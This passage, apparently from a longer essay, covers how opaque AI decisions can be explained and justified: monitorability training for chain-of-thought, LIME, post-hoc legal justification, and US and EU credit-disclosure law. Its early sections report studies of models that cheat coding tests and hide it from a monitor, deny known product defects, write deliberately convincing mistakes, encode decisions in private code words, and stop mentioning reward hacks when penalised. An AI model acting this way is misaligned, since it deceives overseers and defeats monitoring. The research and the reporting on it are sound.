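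People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover, so the same procedure produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. The procedure also requires problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell how to reward each solution. When it works, a reader can check the solution step by step.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Many decisions have no steps that a reader can check in this way. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) has a weaker goal, that a reader can use a model's chain of thought to predict what the model is about to do. The paper calls this monitorability.

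Their training gives the model the same prompt several times and collects a reasoning text and an output each time. A text earns a reward if it makes its own output more likely than the other texts do:

reward = (1/length of output) × ln(P(output | prompt, this text) / average of P(output | prompt, any of the texts)).

Suppose a model processes the same loan application four times, and one attempt ends in the single word "approve". The probability of "approve" is 90% after that attempt's text, and 90%, 10% and 10% after the other three. The average is 50%, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four texts were vague and the probability of "approve" were 50% after each, the reward would be ln 1 = 0.

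A model could also earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "banana" whenever it was going to approve a loan. To discourage this, a second part of the objective penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text. If "banana" had no effect on the original model's loan decisions, giving the word a meaning now incurs a large penalty. Training also concentrates on the least informative texts, so the model gains little by improving texts that were already clear.

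Anwar and colleagues tested this on models whose reasoning had already become less useful. One had learned to write code that passed the visible tests without really solving the problem, and to hide this from a monitor, a second language model that reads the reasoning. Another worked in customer support and had learned to deny known defects in products:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
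| Coding: outputs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Support: denials of a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rows together shows that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of the coding outputs to about 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% to about 2%. The share of genuinely correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Without the penalty that protects the meaning of the text, only 20.7% of programs were correct, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of the honest ones.

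A third model had learned to shorten its reasoning. On difficult science questions, training recovered 56% of the monitorability that the model had lost, but it also brought back about a fifth of the words the model had cut. The judges in all these tests were language models, so the results don't show how well people could follow the text. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains last through further training or hold up when a model tries to evade the monitor.

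The method also helped models with undamaged reasoning, but less. On ethical dilemmas with a hint in the prompt, the share of responses with at least one important step, as Du and colleagues use the term, rose from 24% to 32%, though the margins of error overlap. The texts also became about twice as long.

### A penalty that changed the wording

A model's reasoning can become clearer because the model describes what it was already doing, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or because it starts doing something else, which they call replacement. To see which had happened in the coding test, they combined the old model's reasoning with the new model's code-writing, and the new model's reasoning with the old model's code-writing. Nearly all the improvement came with the new reasoning. The model had moved towards honest plans, which even the old version would have turned into correct programs.

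Training can also change how a model describes its behaviour without changing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a trick that earns a good grade without doing the task properly, like the cheating on the coding tests. The model came from a small experiment and wasn't part of any product.

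According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

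If those signs fairly measure how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to about 80. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model in the first run to mention its hacks less often.

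Both kinds of training score the text, but they reward different things. Google's penalty depended on what the text said, and the model could avoid it by leaving out a few words. Anwar and colleagues' reward depends on whether the text predicts the output, so leaving out the words that predict it lowers the reward. Because their method doesn't judge whether a plan is good or bad, it gives the model no particular reason to hide a bad one.

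The same distinction applies to loans and pictures. Leakage can make a loan decision based on felt pads look like one based on income, and training on heatmaps can move the highlighted area without changing what the network uses. To check whether the basis has changed in each case, a reviewer needs evidence that wasn't part of the training. Anwar and colleagues ran programs on hidden tests, and Google looked at the solutions. The lender could compare applicants who differ only in their felt pads.

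This may become harder with language models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. Better base models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. The researchers expect both trends to make future models harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

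### Which kinds of strangeness training can remove

The methods differ in which of the three grades of strangeness they can reduce:

| Training method | Feature nobody can perceive | Link nobody can see | Link people reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable inputs | Yes | If relevance has its own minimum | If fairness has its own minimum |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes, unless it leaks | If people choose relevant concepts | If people leave the concept out and it doesn't leak |
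| Human attention | Partly | For cues in the wrong place | No |
| Human similarity | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Robust training | Yes | No | No |
| Readable reasoning | Not shown | Only if the model's behaviour changes | Only if the model's behaviour changes |

Combining methods could fill some of these gaps. Robust training would let a classifier keep using the source tag, but training on human attention would discourage this, since people don't look at the corner of a photograph to recognise a horse. Training on human attention would allow the classifier to use a faint texture on the horse's head, which robust training would prevent. The combination might still lower accuracy by several points, and none of these studies tested it.

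Readable reasoning, by contrast, mainly reduces opacity. "This applicant bought felt pads, so I will approve the loan" predicts the decision perfectly and would earn a high reward, but it is as strange as the original formula. Reading it does give the loan officer a chance to object before the money goes out.

Objections of principle are the hardest to train into a model. Training for accuracy doesn't help, because a pattern that people reject as unfair may predict very well, and pictures of where people look contain no information about fairness. Somebody has to decide that a feature shouldn't count and leave it out. Even then, a lender that leaves out neighbourhoods may still use thousands of columns of purchases, and if people in a rich suburb shop differently from everyone else, a network can infer where they live from what they buy.

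## Giving reasons after the decision

A lender or a court can give reasons for an accurate model's output afterwards instead of retraining the model. Those reasons might be an explanation, which describes what produced the output, or a justification, which argues that the output is acceptable. If the felt-pad lender refuses somebody who hasn't bought felt pads and also earns very little, the lack of felt pads explains the refusal, while the low income might justify it. Claude's account of carrying the one similarly supports the answer 95 without describing how the model reached it.

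An after-the-fact justification is an argument, made after a decision, that the decision is acceptable. It is not meant to explain how the decision was made. If such arguments are good enough, it may not matter much that the real basis of a decision is strange.

### One module decides and another argues

Brożek and colleagues propose a system for legal decisions that looks for a justification after reaching a decision. An "intuitive" module, trained on past cases, proposes a decision. A "rational" module then works backwards to find legal rules and facts that support it, using a defeasible logic, in which an argument stands until a stronger one defeats it. Brożek and colleagues compare this backward search to the method of ancient Greek geometers, who assumed the result they wanted and traced it back to something they already knew.

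Suppose a court uses this design for disputes about rental deposits, under three invented rules:

- A landlord may keep the cost of repairing damage beyond normal wear.
- A landlord who doesn't send the tenant a list of the damage within 30 days must return the whole deposit.
- The 30-day limit doesn't apply if the tenant left no forwarding address.

A tenant named Ana paid a €900 deposit. She left a burn on the worktop that costs €300 to repair, and she gave the landlord her new address. The landlord sent the list after 40 days. The intuitive module's proposed decision is that the landlord keep €300, and nobody knows which pattern in the old cases led to that figure.

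The rational module starts from the €300 and finds that the first rule would allow it, since a burn is more than normal wear. It then checks for anything that defeats this argument and finds that the second rule does, because the list was late. The third rule doesn't help the landlord, because Ana left an address. The justification has failed, so the system can't issue the decision.

Brożek and colleagues suggest two ways to continue. After a veto, the intuitive module has to propose something else. Alternatively, the system can revise the rejected proposal, perhaps by removing the €300 deduction, and test the new version. Either way, the court might order a full refund, which the second rule supports and nothing defeats. Ana would then get her €900 back, and the court would give the late list as its reason.

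### Whether judges do the same

Brożek and colleagues think a justification like this is enough, and they argue by comparison with human judges. They hold that judges, like everyone else, decide mostly unconsciously and find their arguments later, mainly to answer critics. This differs from the traditional view, in which a judge reasons from rules and facts to a verdict and that reasoning justifies it. If human verdicts can still be rational, their rationality must depend on whether someone can defend them rather than on how they were reached, and a machine's verdict can be defended in the same way.

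The psychological premise is weaker than it sounds. Brožek and colleagues allow that argument sometimes has an indirect or limited influence on a decision, and in Ana's case even a limited influence was worth €300. If judges also drop verdicts they find they can't defend, the need for a defence shapes what they decide. That supports a design that can reject an output when it finds no adequate defence, but not a program that only writes an argument for whatever the model produces.

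Judges' reasons are not necessarily good enough just because people accept them. Participants in Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments overestimated how well they understood judges. People may be too easily satisfied with human justifications, and if so, having AI systems justify their decisions the way judges do would repeat the same faults.

### A search that always succeeds

The veto is useful only if it stops bad decisions. Suppose any one line of argument has a 5% chance of appearing to justify a wrong decision, and the rational module can try 50 independent lines. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Suppose also that the intuitive module is right in 80% of cases and that 99% of its right decisions pass. If only 5% of its wrong decisions passed, about 99% of the decisions the system issued would be right. If 92% passed, only 81% would be right, compared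 with 80% without the check. A more powerful search can therefore make a justification weaker evidence that the decision is right, unless the system searches equally hard for arguments against it.

Even with a strict search, the intuitive module still decides the outcome where the rules allow more than one. If Ana's landlord had sent the list on time, and one builder had quoted €200 for the repair and another €400, the first rule would support any deduction between those figures. The module might choose €400 for tenants from one part of town and €200 for tenants from another, because past judges did. Each judgment would have a sound justification, but nothing would justify the difference between them. Checking one case at a time would never reveal that difference, so someone would have to compare tenants who differ only in where they live.

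A justification that played no part in a decision also doesn't predict the next one. If the felt-pad lender tells a refused applicant that her income is too low, she might find a better job and apply again. The formula puts her risk at 6% whatever she earns, so the lender would refuse her again.

### Short descriptions that predict

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that a simplified explanation is often sufficient for judging whether a decision was justified, provided it is brief enough to understand and lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance. It doesn't have to be complete or match what happens inside the model.

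Everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires often have both properties. When a city council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that decided the vote. Scans of the councillors' brains would explain the vote more completely, but the explanation would be much less useful to residents. Zerilli argues that a machine doing a person's job should normally be held to the same standard as the person, especially since brains and neural networks are both too complicated to follow part by part.

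Zerilli imagines a program that rates prisoners as high risk if their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and they are older than 21. Someone who knows this rule can work out that an 18-year-old with an offence scored at 7 will get a low rating, and can ask whether the rule is fair. Real systems can be nearly as easy to summarise. One American tool has 137 variables, but researchers found that they could predict its ratings from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

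Requiring explanations to predict decisions stops the felt-pad lender from saying "your income is too low", but some false explanations would still pass. If felt pads and carbon-monoxide monitors always sold together, "we lend to people who buy monitors" would match every decision until somebody bought only one. Zerilli accepts a similar case, in which a model uses age and criminal history but the explanation cites race, which is correlated with both. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It might alert people to discrimination, but a prisoner who relied on it to correct a mistake in the data would check the wrong entry.

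It is also unclear how accurate the predictions have to be. Zerilli proposes that they should be no worse than predictions based on the reasons people give for their own decisions, but admits that nobody may be able to measure how accurate those are. Zerilli also assumes that the systems can't deceive anyone. That assumption is safe for a credit formula, but not for the language models that have learned to hide their cheating from a monitor.

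Zerilli's argument has an exception, which is its most important part for strange decisions: a short, accurate description helps people who already know what would count as a good reason in that field. Someone who learns that a classifier identifies wolves by the snow around them can reject the reason at once, but someone who learns that a lender relies on felt pads may still not know whether that is a good reason. Zerilli grants that even a fuller account of the system might not settle such a case, because people may know only that the correlation exists, and adds that it would be rash to dismiss the pattern just because it is counterintuitive.

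### The parole clerk

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, are much less willing to accept simplified explanations. Their main target is a program called LIME, which explains one output of a complicated model f by building a simple formula g that behaves like f near that case. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where z runs over variants of the case, π(z) gives more weight to the variants closest to it, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

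Babic and Cohen illustrate the problem with an imaginary law school that admits students on their college grades and entrance test scores. On 150 invented applicants, a straight dividing line makes nine mistakes and a small neural network, which draws a curve, makes six. If the school uses the network but explains it with a straight line, the line and the curve almost coincide near a test score of 165. But at 175, the line puts the required average grade at about 3.0, while the network requires about 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the explanation would aim too low.

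LIME would normally draw a new line for each applicant, which Babic and Cohen consider just as bad. Two rejected applicants who compared explanations might find that each would have been admitted under the other's line. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

That seems too harsh on LIME. Two lines that describe different parts of a curve don't contradict each other. If the school tells each applicant that the formula holds only for scores close to theirs, it hasn't misled anyone. The explanation is still of little use to an applicant who needs to improve a lot, so the school should also say how far from her present scores the formula stays accurate.

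Their criticism applies better to their imagined example of a parole clerk. A prisoner asks why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone granted parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. The clerk does not know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone released that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk would have found that pattern too.

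Babic and Cohen would prefer the clerk to admit that nobody knows why the judge decided this way, and then say that the decision is defensible on several grounds, including that a diploma might have helped. Brożek and colleagues want their rational module to produce a very similar kind of justification. The clerk's answer is objectionable because it presents a justification as an explanation, and labelling it as a justification would fix that.

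A reason given after the decision may not give people what they are owed, even if it is honestly labelled. Babic and Cohen discuss Gillian Hadfield's view that a bank may give any legitimate reason that is true of the applicant, such as a low credit score, even if it isn't what led the model to refuse. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen similarly argues that officials often need to believe only that their reasons justify the decision, not that those reasons led them to it. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a man whose date turns him down and tells him it's because he is under six feet tall. He later sees the same person with someone shorter. It wouldn't console him to hear that height is a permissible reason for rejecting people.

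The dating example shows what people expect when they ask for a reason, but nobody has a right to a second date. Discrimination provides a better argument for disclosing the actual basis of a decision. A bank could refuse an applicant because of her race and truthfully tell her that her credit score is low. The low score would be a sound justification for the refusal, but citing it would hide the discrimination she needs to know about to challenge the bank.

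Babic and Cohen conclude that it is better to use a readable model where appropriate and to be open about any loss of accuracy. This would solve the problem of sincerity, but it wouldn't make felt pads a more convincing reason.

### What American lenders must disclose

US federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender whose model never scored income therefore can't give low income as the reason, even if it would be a true and respectable one. It has to name the factors it did use, whether or not the applicant can see what they have to do with creditworthiness.

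The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. In the commentary's example, the lender can give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the period was too short. Selbst and Barocas describe a scoring system from 1980 under which an applicant two years into a tenancy would have raised their score by moving house. If told only "length of residence", that applicant would probably have decided to stay.

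The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. This advice suits a model with a few important features. If a network refuses an applicant by adding up small contributions from 1,000 purchases, a list of the four largest would be accurate but may explain very little of the decision.

In a circular announced in May 2022, the CFPB confirmed that these duties apply to lenders who use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). A second circular dealt with lenders who tick a reason on the bureau's sample form that doesn't accurately identify their real one (CFPB, 2023). CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau acted on the general grounds that guidance that went beyond the law was unlawful, and that it should reissue lawful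 guidance only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance.

The withdrawal left the underlying law and the commentary in force, and neither makes an exception for machine learning. A lender still has to name the factors its model scored, but it no longer has the bureau's more detailed advice on how to do this with a complex model.

### What Europeans can ask for

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such automated decisions. The court ruled that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description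 of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Lucie's bank would fail this test because it could show her every multiplication in its network but not what had counted against her. A bank that offered her only an after-the-fact justification would also fail, because the court asked for the principles the company actually applied.

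Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to explanation, which also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organisation using the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The law firm Cobalt notes that these include assessing creditworthiness.

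The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Shortly before that, the EU adopted an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. It postpones the rules for classifying systems like the lender's as high-risk, and the main duties that follow, until 2 December 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026). It doesn't postpone Article 86, so on paper this right already applies, but it depends on the high-risk classification. On the most natural reading, applicants will get little use out of the right before the classification rules take effect, though a court could disagree.

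Some people may not benefit from Article 86 even after the date it starts to apply. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly (public authorities have until August 2030 to comply). A private lender that installs its model before then and makes no significant design changes could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Its customers would still have their GDPR rights if the decision was automated.

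### Felt pads in a refusal letter

The felt-pad lender might consider three different reasons for a letter to an applicant it has refused. The applicant also has a low income, which the model never scored:

| Reason in the letter | Did the model use it? | Would changing it reverse the refusal? | Does it meet the US rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase of felt pads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low income | No | No | No |
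| Purchase history | Yes, but the wording is vague | Only if the applicant guesses which purchase | Doubtful, since reasons must be specific |

In Europe, the lender could also tell her that it approves applications with a risk below 4%, and that it would have put her risk at 2% instead of 6% if its records had shown felt pads. For a model with one feature, that is a complete account of the decision. The decision is no longer opaque, but it is as strange as before. None of these laws requires the lender to tell her why felt pads should matter, and the lender may not know.

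The letter is still useful. If she bought felt pads with cash or from another shop, she can ask the lender to correct its records. A regulator who hears about the felt pads can check whether they sold mostly in a rich suburb and are acting as a proxy for people's addresses. If the letter had mentioned only her income, nobody would have known to check the felt pads.

She could also buy a packet of felt pads, which would get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it. If 2,000 people with a 6% risk of default did the same, they would join the 2,000 original buyers, whose risk is 2%, and the default rate among buyers would rise to the lender's cutoff of 4%. Felt pads would then no longer be enough to get anyone approved. A lender that has to disclose its features therefore has a reason to prefer ones that are hard to fake, whether or not they make sense to its customers.

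If the lender wants to give low income as a reason, it can make the reason true by adopting the design with two modules. The model would propose a refusal, which would stand only if an ordinary rule about affordability supported it. Income would then be part of what produced the decision, and the lender could list it in the letter alongside the felt pads. Applicants with good incomes would no longer be refused a loan for lacking felt pads, though which applicants with low incomes got a loan would still depend on felt pads.
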